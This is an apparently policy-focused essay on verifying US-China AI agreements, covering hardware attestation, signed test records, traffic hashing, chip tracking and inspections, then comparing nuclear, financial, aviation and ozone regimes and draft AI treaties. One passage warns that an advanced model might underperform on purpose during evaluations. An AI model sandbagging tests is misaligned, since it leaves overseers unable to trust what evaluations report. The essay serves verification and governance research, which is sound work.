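*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how two parties would use a secure hardware environment to run a test. Both first examine the test program. Each then asks for a report on what software the chip is running, signed with a secret key stored in the chip, a step called remote attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted weights and the testers send the encrypted tasks, which the hardware unlocks only for the approved program. Only the agreed output leaves the environment, and it could be as little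 as "pass" or "fail".

AISI has used this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software. A British institute and an American company have little reason to attack each other's hardware, but the United States and China do have reason to, and a government that extracted a chip's secret key could sign false reports. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of this and related technology. Nvidia did not design its version to withstand advanced physical attacks, and a government that controls the building where the chips are kept could easily attempt them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the evidence is also only as reliable as the manufacturer's own systems. Beijing is unlikely to trust Nvidia any more than Washington trusts Huawei.

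Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in a chip after making it. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly the number of data-centre chips shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

A shared test site would require a much smaller purchase. Baker and colleagues call this arrangement a trusted cluster. The American side would supply, guard and operate the computers, so it would know that they ran the test faithfully. The Chinese side would control the room around them, blocking radio signals, searching people on their way out and making sure that only the agreed result left. The two governments would need only a few such sites, but they would have to let each other's staff work there.

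### What a signed record proves

After the test, the hardware signs a record that ties the result to the model and the tasks. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) shows one way to build such a record. The system hashes the weights once at startup, and later records refer to that hash, to the hashes of the inputs and to the instructions the model received. An auditor who has only the hashes can confirm that this model produced this output from these inputs.

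In a small experiment, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) tested whether someone could pass off a forged result by attaching the signature from a different run. The check rejected the forgery. The experiment used software that imitated a security chip and a stand-in for the model's hash, so it showed that the logic of the record works, but not that a real chip would resist an attacker.

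Even a perfect record proves only that the testers ran the agreed program. If that program allowed too few attempts or tokens, the score would be misleading even if the record was accurate. A sealed environment can make this problem worse, because both governments would have to approve each new piece of code the testers wanted to try. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors working at a shared site might be better for tests that need frequent changes. They also warn that it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced model was not underperforming on purpose.

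### Comparing the tested model with the one in use

If China offers the model to the public, American testers can run some of the same tasks on the public version and compare the scores. This is only a rough check, because the public version has safeguards and two different models can have similar scores.

In a stronger method, the computers that run the model sign each answer together with the hash of the model's weights. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that this requires the company's active cooperation and a key-management system, which AI services don't yet have.

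The alternative is to record everything and check a sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. Foreign inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. The inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data inside a sealed site. Computers there run the same requests through the committed model and check that it gives the same answers.

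The sample can be small. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks have a 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ chance of finding at least one false record. For example, if China serves one request in 1,000 with a model it never submitted for testing, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of those requests, whether the data centre handles a million requests a day or a billion.

Until recently, rounding made such comparisons inexact. If a chip that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits but have the same problem, so an honest re-run that adds numbers in a different order may differ slightly from the original. If inspectors tolerate small differences, the operator can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre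 with 200,000 chips could smuggle out about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows how to remove most of this uncertainty. The rounding follows rules that software can reproduce, so a re-run can match the original exactly.

### When neither government trusts the other's chips

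*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, June 2026) combines these pieces for the worst case, in which each government assumes that the other has tampered with every chip it supplies. That assumption is reasonable to plan for because researchers have hidden malicious functions in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon. This change is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

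Cankaya therefore proposes that each government bring its own computer to the sealed site, so that they don't have to find a chip they both trust. Both computers check the same sample, and no result leaves unless they agree. Splitters made of fused glass fibre also give each side a copy of whatever the other side's device sends. Inspectors can examine a splitter fairly easily because it has no circuits in which to hide anything.

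If the operator can't produce the data behind a hash, it has broken the rules. If a re-run gives a different answer, the operator may have lied or a computer may have malfunctioned. The governments would need to agree in advance on how to investigate, but Cankaya doesn't specify a procedure. Without an agreed procedure, a cheating operator could blame every discrepancy on a malfunction, or a real malfunction could end the agreement.

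### People, mathematics or equipment?

On 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* through the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between scientists from China and the West. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that governments first have to turn their goals into concrete claims that someone can check. "The model with this hash completed the attack in fewer than five of 100 attempts" is such a claim, whereas "China tests its models thoroughly" is too vague to check.

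Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The methods in earlier work fit these headings roughly as follows.

Oversight relies on people, such as inspectors who watch a test, auditors who read its logs and employees who report violations. It needs little new technology, but an inspector with enough access to be sure of the result may also learn the developer's secrets.

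According to an article in Lawfare, a country could run an agreed program on its private data and prove mathematically to a rival that the result is correct, while revealing nothing else. In the strongest version, nobody has to trust the chip that runs the program. But *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that such proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. At 300 seconds each, a test with 1,000 short questions would take about three and a half days, and it would probably take longer for a model like Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters. The paper proposes a faster method that checks samples of the computation, which gives strong statistical evidence instead of a full proof.

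Infrastructure-based checks use equipment such as secure chips, network taps and shared test sites. They can handle large models at nearly full speed, but somebody has to build, install and guard the equipment.

Scher and Thiergart's plan for authentic evaluations depends mainly on infrastructure. They would use trusted execution environments if the chips proved secure enough, and otherwise fall back on inspectors. Baker and colleagues want more redundancy. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually detect violations without the others:

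- security features inside AI chips
- network taps between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Several layers of verification make cheating harder than any single layer would, because a government that tampers with chips needs engineers to do it, and any of them might talk. But in the next year or two, a US-China agreement would have to rely mostly on people, because the technical layers are still prototypes.

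Companies are now building some of those prototypes. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support such tools, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot that taps and re-runs the work of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing has connected monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, so the results should be more credible than a company's own demonstration. Amodo reported no results from either project. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested their traffic-hashing device in hardware, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers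 for a few months.

There is interest in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University research centre, Dong calls on Chinese, American and other scientists to work out independent checks that don't expose model weights or trade secrets.

### Looking for a model that nobody declared

China could pass every check so far with one model and keep a better one for its own use. It could run the hidden model in a data centre inspectors know about or in one they don't.

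In a known data centre, inspectors can compare the work the operator declares with the work the chips could have done. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If power meters and re-runs account for 90% of them, and the chips are H100s working at 40% of their top speed, the unexplained 10% could supply about 10²⁴ FLOP of training a month. A hidden model would then take ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same 10% would be enough in one month, so measurements have to become more precise as data centres grow.

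Scher and Thiergart would find unknown data centres by tracking chips, because only a few factories make advanced chips, while a developer can divide training among many small sites. Inspectors would record chips as they left the factory, count them at each data centre and install cameras to check that they stayed there. Response times could also help verify a chip's location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server's message within a 10-millisecond round trip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer from somewhere else. The United States also can't easily apply these methods to chips made by Chinese factories or already smuggled.

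Large data centres are also hard to conceal, because they use a lot of power and give off heat that satellites can detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that outsiders can find a hidden site if it has about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent. It adds that this figure comes from a single analysis, which did not establish how small a site outsiders could find, and that researchers have hardly studied what happens when a government tries to hide one. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s could reach the EU threshold in about a month. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would allow no more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Satellites could not detect a group of 17, so enforcing that limit would depend on chip records, inspections and informants.

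Running a finished model needs far fewer chips than training one. Kimi K3 would fit in the memory of 35 H100s, which a government could put in an ordinary office. Chip monitoring can make it difficult to train a strong model in secret, but it is unlikely to reveal a small team using one. Baker and colleagues limit their plan to activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

### How inspections add up

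Repeated visits can find what a single visit would miss. Suppose China has declared 50 large data centres and is training a secret model in one of them. Inspectors visit five randomly chosen sites each month and always recognise the violation if they visit that centre. They have a 10% chance of finding it each month, so the chance that they have found it after *n* months is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Months of inspections | Chance of detection |
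|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 12 | 72% |
| 24 | 92% |

Two years of visits would almost certainly expose a permanent violation. But if the secret training took only three months, China would have a 73% chance of avoiding detection. For a 90% chance of detecting the training in that time, inspectors would need to visit about 27 of the 50 sites every month.

The calculation also assumes that each visit has an independent chance of finding the violation. If there is a one-in-three chance that the secret chips are behind a false wall that no inspector will notice, inspections can't raise the chance of detection above 67%, however many there are. Using different methods then helps more than adding visits. If intelligence agencies have a 30% chance of discovering the violation within a year, whistleblowers have a 20% chance, and all three methods are independent, the combined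 chance of detection after 12 months rises from 72% to 84%. This might be enough to deter a government that would lose a great deal by being caught.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If one visit in 50 wrongly suggests a violation, a year with 60 visits would lead to about one false accusation.

Employees are a promising source of information because building a frontier model takes so many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A whistleblower programme could give employees private access to their employer's declarations and regular meetings with inspectors, so that they would not attract attention by asking to speak to an inspector. A government could respond by using a small, closely watched team. As AI takes over more of the research, such a team could achieve more, and fewer people would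 know about the secret work.

### Which checks need the rival's consent?

Researchers often sort verification methods by how much access they require. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) divides them into methods that need little or no access to the suspected country, methods that need its approval, and methods that depend on rules for advanced hardware.

| Method | Does the rival have to consent? | Readiness or cost |
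|---|---|---|
| Testing public services and published weights | No | In use now |
| Satellites and intelligence | No | In use now, with unclear success against concealment |
| Location and user checks on exported chips | The buyer accepts them as a condition of sale | About a year |
| Whistleblower programmes | Yes, for regular contact with staff | Under a year |
| Inspectors who count chips | Yes | Could start immediately |
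| Signed proof that tested and deployed models match | Yes | 1–4 years, or longer if chips need replacing |
| Network taps inside data centres | Yes | 0.2–1.5% of the data centre's cost |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the estimate for exported chips. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that taps would cost between $20 million and $150 million for a $10 billion data centre. Scher and Thiergart made the other time estimates in 2024. The rounding problem has since become easier, but nobody has shown that the chips are secure enough.

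In *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative outlines a complete scheme that combines simple monitoring devices in data centres with a site that both governments have checked. It judges that the scheme could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Funding so far suggests that they have not. Baker and colleagues found grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one leading type of monitoring device, and an expected $2–10 million in 2025 for a wider range of hardware.

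Without consent, a government can learn that a rival has a large data centre, but usually not which model runs there. Scher and Thiergart mention stealing the rival's model and testing it as one way round this. That might settle the question, but it is what the protocols above are designed to prevent.

Consent is hardest to get when the same building contains both permitted and forbidden work. An article in War on the Rocks compares this to biotechnology, where a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors may see valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons. A data centre could likewise serve a public chatbot, train a secret model and process military intelligence on the same chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise governments to build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites and other computing facilities. Governments can do this without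 a rival's agreement, and separating the facilities is much cheaper before construction than afterwards.

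## How have other fields coped when major states stayed out?

Most strong checks on a rival's AI models need the rival's consent. Governments have had to make rules without important states before, on nuclear testing, money laundering, aviation and the ozone layer. Outsiders usually complied when they needed something the members controlled, such as banks, airports or export markets. The nuclear test ban gave its members no such leverage, and after 30 years neither the United States nor China has ratified it. An AI testing scheme without China would have some leverage, but less than the most successful of these schemes had.

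### A test ban that never took effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, and 187 states have signed it. Tonga's ratification in the summer of 2026 brought the number of parties to 179, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

The nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force because 44 specific states must all ratify it first. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* explains that these are the states that had nuclear research or power reactors when the treaty was negotiated. The rule prevents the treaty from binding some nuclear powers while leaving others free, but it also gives each of the 44 states a veto.

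The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs to take effect. The United States signed in 1996, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. China also signed in 1996 and has shown little sign of ratifying before the United States does. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. In a 2025 declaration published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, a conference of the treaty's supporters regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among these states.

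The signatories built the treaty's monitoring network anyway. They set up a preparatory commission two months after the treaty opened for signature, and its staff started work in 1997. By the end of 2025, 293 of the 321 planned stations were operating, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The stations detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. China and the United States both host stations, and another station in China qualified in 2025.

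North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the test-ban treaty's monitoring network detected all of them. The first had a yield of less than a kiloton, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon, which helped show that the explosion was nuclear.

North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test since India and Pakistan did in 1998. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty probably deserves only part of the credit, because the Soviet Union and the United States had stopped testing before it existed. Detection did not deter North Korea. President Trump has accused Russia and China of secret tests, which they deny, and the treaty's monitoring network may miss a very small explosion. Inspectors could look for evidence on site, but they have no right to do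 so until the treaty takes effect. Until then they can only practise, and they planned to hold their first large field exercise since 2014 in Namibia in 2026.

The nuclear test ban shows that governments can build and pay for a shared technical body long before they agree on binding rules. But a nuclear explosion sends signals across borders whether or not the country responsible cooperates. An AI model's abilities produce no such signals, so a worldwide network of AI testers could examine only the models that developers published or handed over.

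### A list that moves money

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, but it is not based on a treaty. The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries founded it in 1989, and China joined in 2007. Evaluators assess how well each country, member or not, applies the standards, and FATF names those with serious weaknesses on two public lists.

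Countries on the "black list" are not cooperating, and FATF calls on other states to take countermeasures against them. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their weaknesses and face no official sanctions, according to U4 Helpdesk's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023). But banks risk heavy fines if they handle criminal money, so they may check payments from grey-listed countries more closely or stop dealing with banks there.

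Estimates of how much grey-listing reduces capital inflows vary. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017 and found that inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP when a country joined the grey list. Some earlier studies had found little or no effect. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) used newer methods to separate the effect of the listing from other causes and put the fall at 1.3–2.6%. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $50 billion, the older estimate means a loss of $3.8 billion a quarter and the newer one $0.65–1.3 billion. Only 40–70% of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list.

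Even the lower figures would worry a finance minister. U4 Helpdesk reports that grey-listing has led countries to carry out reforms, but whether the reforms reduce crime is less clear. Lagarda and Verastegui measured financial flows rather than money laundering, and they cite researchers who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance.

A coalition of governments could, without a treaty, publish a similar list of countries that fail to make their AI developers test for dangerous abilities. Cloud providers, insurers and large customers might then avoid models from those countries. But banks respond to FATF's lists because their own regulators punish carelessness. A company that uses an untested model usually faces no such penalty, and people can download open-weight models without going through an intermediary that could refuse them.

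The evidence also comes mainly from countries with little power over the banks that avoid them. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the effect was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in those most open to trade and foreign capital. Kida and Paetzold left China out of their study because of its size and other unusual features. FATF seems more cautious with large states. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on either list.

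### Rating foreign aviation regulators

The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum safety standards and audits how well its 193 member states supervise their airlines. ICAO can publish poor audit results, but it can't bar an airline from another country's airspace. National regulators can, and the most influential of them is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

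The FAA began planning its own ratings after a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990. It rates each country's regulator rather than its airlines, using eight elements of ICAO's standards, such as aviation law, staff training and surveillance (FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*). Regulators that meet the standards are rated Category 1, and the rest are rated Category 2.

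Under a policy published in the Federal Register (2022), the FAA reviews the risk in each rated country at least once a year, and bad findings from an ICAO audit count against a country. If the FAA has concerns, it can tell the foreign regulator informally before starting a formal assessment. In the meantime, it freezes the country's air services to the United States at their current level. Between the assessment and the rating decision, the regulator can show that it has corrected its faults. A regulator that fails gets a plan for correcting them and can ask for another assessment.

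The FAA, for example, lowered Mexico's safety rating to Category 2 in May 2021 and restored it to Category 1 two years later, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety News*. Mexican airlines kept their existing American routes in the meantime but missed out on growth.

The FAA found deficiencies in two thirds of the regulators in its first assessments, but by 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1. The FAA presents this as evidence that the programme works. The comparison somewhat overstates the programme's success, because the FAA drops countries from the list when their airlines have no services to the United States and their regulators have little contact with the FAA. Some failing regulators may therefore be missing from the figures, though this probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

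ICAO made its audits compulsory only in 1999, several years after the American ratings began. The United States, a large market, had acted alone and an international system followed, but the FAA was enforcing standards that nearly every state had already accepted. Other markets now apply ICAO's standards too. China, for example, accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet the ICAO minimum (Trager, Harack and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023).

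AI has no equivalent of those accepted standards. Officials can also refuse to let an aircraft land, while a model's weights can cross a border in a file. Finally, even a good regulator can miss a danger. The American regulator, the FAA, had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed within five months. China grounded the type on 11 March 2019, two days before the FAA did, so a country that relied only on the FAA would have kept the aircraft flying for those two days.

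### Trade rules that protected the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest case of members using trade to bring outsiders in. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and many industrial processes. The main producers, including the United States and the European Community, negotiated it but feared that factories would move to countries that stayed out.

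Members therefore banned imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in January 1990, and exports to them starting in January 1993, under UNEP's *Article 4*. They later banned imports of listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They also agreed to consider banning products made with CFCs but no longer containing any.

That last threat worried South Korea. The country was quickly increasing its CFC production and could probably have met its own needs. But its electronics industry, which used CFCs to clean components, exported $13.5 billion of goods in 1989, and its main markets were in member countries. South Korea joined in 1992, as OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes. It had other reasons to join, such as technical help and the prospect of money for the transition.

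In 1993 a panel of experts advised members of the Montreal Protocol against banning imports of goods made with CFCs in non-member countries. Inspectors often could not find any trace of the chemicals in a finished circuit board, and where they could, the tests would have cost far more than they were worth. The members dropped the idea, but the threat of a ban had already helped persuade South Korea to join.

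India and China made clear that, despite the trade restrictions, they would join only if richer members helped to pay. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund for developing countries, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million to cover India and China if they joined. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply, and China's use of the chemicals almost doubled between 1986 and 1994. Both countries joined, and eventually every UN member did.

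By 1993 worldwide production and use of CFCs and a related group of chemicals had fallen by about 60%, but the OECD could not separate the effects of trade rules, money and cheaper substitutes. According to Duncan Brack, who studied the trade rules, negotiators disagreed about whether the rules were meant mainly to attract members or to stop industry from moving to non-member countries.

DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, called the case "remarkably particular", and AI testing lacks several of its advantages. Chemical companies found substitutes for CFCs, often cheaply, but a developer can't easily replace a model's programming skill with something useless for hacking. China was also a poor country in the late 1980s and wanted foreign money and technology, whereas it is now one of the two leading producers of AI.

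### When does a club grow?

The economist William Nordhaus developed a general theory of such arrangements for climate policy. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone, so each country would rather let others make the cuts. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) found that without penalties for outsiders, the only stable coalitions were those that cut emissions very little. Small trade penalties could hold together a large coalition that cut emissions much more.

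Nordhaus modelled the penalty as a uniform tariff on everything that members import from outsiders. Customs officers would not have to work out how much carbon was emitted in making each product, which avoids the problem that defeated the ban on goods made with CFCs.

A country joins such a club if the penalty for staying out is larger than the cost of joining. Suppose every outsider exports $100 billion of goods a year and loses 5% of the value of what it sells to members. If members buy a share *s* of its exports, staying out costs it $5 billion × *s* a year. At first, members buy 40% of each outsider's exports, and each of the first three countries to join adds 10 percentage points to that share for the remaining outsiders.

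| Country | Cost of joining | Members' share of its exports when it decides | Penalty for staying out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.9 billion | 40% | $2.0 billion | Joins |
| B | $2.4 billion | 50% | $2.5 billion | Joins |
| C | $2.9 billion | 60% | $3.0 billion | Joins |
| D | $6.0 billion | 70% | $3.5 billion | Stays out |

B would have stayed out if A had not joined first, and C joined only because both A and B had. The OECD noticed the same effect in the Montreal Protocol, where each new member reduced the market left to outsiders. The founders must therefore be large enough to attract the first country. If they had bought only 35% of exports, staying out would have cost A $1.75 billion, and nobody would have joined.

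Joining would cost country D $6 billion, and the penalty for staying out could never exceed $5 billion, so D would stay out even if members bought all its exports. A payment of $3 billion a year would change its decision, because D would then gain $6.5 billion by joining. India and China were in roughly this position in 1990.

The club can also shrink. If a founder that bought 20% of exports left after A, B and C had joined, B and C would each face a penalty of only $2 billion and would leave. A would then face a penalty of $1 billion and leave too.

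The example leaves out the harm that penalties can do to the members themselves. Tariffs make their imports more expensive, and a large outsider can retaliate. A club therefore grows most easily when its members have big markets, joining requires little, and outsiders can't hurt the members in return.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues proposed a club of this kind for civilian AI in 2023. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, much as the FAA rates aviation regulators. The scheme would work as follows:

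1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum standards for testing and overseeing frontier models.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law. It might, for example, require a licence for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The national regulator supervises the developers, and the developers or outside evaluators test the models.
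4. The organisation checks whether the country has the right laws and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
5. Certified countries refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export AI chips to those countries.

Certifying countries solves part of the secrecy problem. If an international body inspected OpenAI and Moonshot directly, its staff could learn how their models work and tell a rival. Under this scheme, American officials would see OpenAI's secrets and Chinese officials would see Moonshot's, which is much easier for both governments to accept. A small country without its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

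The drawback is that every member has to trust every other member's regulator. An aviation auditor can compare a regulator's work with decades of inspection and accident records, but an AI auditor would have far less evidence to use. A government that wanted to give its companies an advantage could run a regulator that appeared competent but never found anything wrong.

Trager and colleagues also suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Normally, members of a club hope that others will bear the cost of punishing outsiders. Under this rule, a member that kept trading freely with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate, so enforcement would become the default. As in the example above, the risk is that if a key market left, other members might have to choose between trading with it and keeping their certificates, and more of them could leave.

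### What if the outsider is China?

Suppose the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and most other rich democracies join such a scheme, but China, which has its own open-weight models and some of its own AI chips, does not.

The import ban would put little pressure on Chinese developers that give their weights away, but it would also cover products made with their models, such as a car part that a Thai factory designed using Kimi K3 or software that a Brazilian company wrote with it. The Montreal Protocol's experts advised against this kind of ban, which covers products made with a restricted substance but not containing it. AI usually leaves no trace in the product to test for, so customs officers would have to rely on the exporter's word.

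Members could avoid the tracing problem with Nordhaus's uniform tariff. China exports more than $3.5 trillion of goods a year. If members bought half of them, a 2% tariff would come to about $35 billion a year, far more than Chinese developers would have to spend on tests. But the United States has already put much higher tariffs on Chinese goods for other reasons. In 2025 China responded by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the two countries agreed to a truce. A tariff over AI testing could provoke the same response, and some members might prefer to leave the club.

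Chips offer a stronger incentive because Chinese developers still want American ones. But the United States could offer them as a reward only by relaxing its current export controls. Trager and colleagues treat certification as necessary for chip exports but not sufficient, so China could meet every standard and still get no chips. The incentive will also weaken as Chinese chips improve.

China could also attract members of its own. Joining the club might require a developing country to give up cheap Chinese models, so it could stay out to keep them and perhaps join China's World AI Cooperation Organization instead. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2024 that overlapping institutions make it easier for dissatisfied countries to choose the forum they prefer or set up a rival one.

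The scheme would work better at stopping AI developers from moving abroad to avoid testing. Some of the Montreal Protocol's negotiators cared most about stopping factories from moving to non-members, and an AI club could do the same for data centres. An American developer could not easily move to a small uncertified country, because that country would struggle to buy enough advanced chips. Most countries depend on members' technology and markets, which puts them closer to South Korea's position in 1990 than to China's today. A club could therefore bring nearly every other country under common testing rules even if China stayed out.

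The Montreal Protocol allows members to trade with a non-member if they find that it fully complies with the rules and it has submitted data to show this. A similar exemption for AI could let China take part without joining an agreement. China would keep its own law and regulator, as its officials insist, and still gain access to members' markets by showing that its developers run equivalent tests. The members would need a way to check the Chinese results, and the United States would have to accept a finding that its main competitor complies.

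## What would a treaty add, and could one come in time?

A club of countries could pressure China, but it could not oblige China to open a laboratory or hold back a model. China would have to accept such an obligation itself, which states normally do by treaty. A treaty could give each country a right to inspect the others, cover models that nobody sells, and make one country's restraint conditional on another's. Researchers have drafted several such agreements, but the United States and China have not opened negotiations on one, and treaties with thorough inspections have usually taken years to agree on.

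### What a treaty could do that national rules can't

National officials can inspect a company only where their law applies. The European Commission can demand access to a Chinese model on the European market, but not to one that its developer uses only in Beijing. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would close this gap. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk. Under their draft, a country suspected of cheating would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

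MIRI took the idea of inspecting suspicious sites from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand such an inspection in another member's territory. No member used that right in the convention's first 25 years. MIRI's version would also be easy to block, because a governing council, with the United States and China as its first two members, would have to approve each such inspection by consensus. Routine inspections might matter more. START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

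A treaty could also apply to internal deployment and military models, which national testing rules mostly don't cover. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally have their treaty cover both civilian and military models. Armed forces have accepted limits before. START I, for example, required each side to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. But inspectors can count missiles. To learn what a military AI model can do, they would have to test it, and few armies would let a rival do that. In practice, a first treaty would probably leave military models untested, even if its text covered them.

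If the EU makes a developer wait for tests, developers in China still don't have to wait. Under a treaty, each country would hold back a dangerous model on the understanding that the other did the same, and could stop holding back if the other cheated. A treaty with inspections could give each side some of the confidence it needs before it will test.

A treaty could also set one threshold for everyone, whereas the EU's and California's now differ by a factor of ten. In MIRI's draft, the head of a technical body could change the agreed figures at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China accepted it.

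MIRI's draft treaty sets deadlines for answering accusations. A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation did not satisfy the accuser, the council could step in. If it found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the country give up AI chips or call for sanctions. That might work for a dispute between two smaller members. But if the United States accused China, the two countries would be judging their own dispute, and neither could outvote the other.

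A treaty can also outlast the government that signed it, because it binds the state whoever is in power. Executive orders are easier to reverse. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and a later president could do the same to Executive Order 14409. But states can usually leave treaties too. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, and the think tank Chatham House also cites US withdrawals from climate accords and the World Health Organization. EU law may be harder to undo than a treaty, because amending the AI Act requires approval from the European Parliament and a large majority of member states.

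### Where national rules do better

Governments can make national rules much faster than treaties. The White House went from an executive order to a finished testing framework in two months. National rules are also easier to revise. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law, whereas amending a treaty usually requires every member to ratify the change.

Courts also enforce national rules, and a treaty would depend on the same courts. Scholefield and colleagues would have each member state pause its own developers' work when a test goes badly. Steven Hoffman and others found in 2022 that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. According to Scholefield and colleagues, treaties have done better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms.

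Governments that want a treaty therefore have good reason to legislate first. Their regulators would learn which tests work and would already have the powers a treaty would require them to use.

### Three designs

Proposals for an AI treaty differ most in how much they rely on capability evaluations. Scholefield and colleagues make tests the centre of their Conditional AI Safety Treaty, while MIRI's draft mainly limits computing power. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set testing standards and monitor compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear facilities. A Secure Chips Agreement would support this agency, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) supports the IAEA.

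| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | MIRI's draft | Belfield's agency and chip agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Training above a compute threshold set by safety institutes | Approval needed above 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²⁴ | About 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time |
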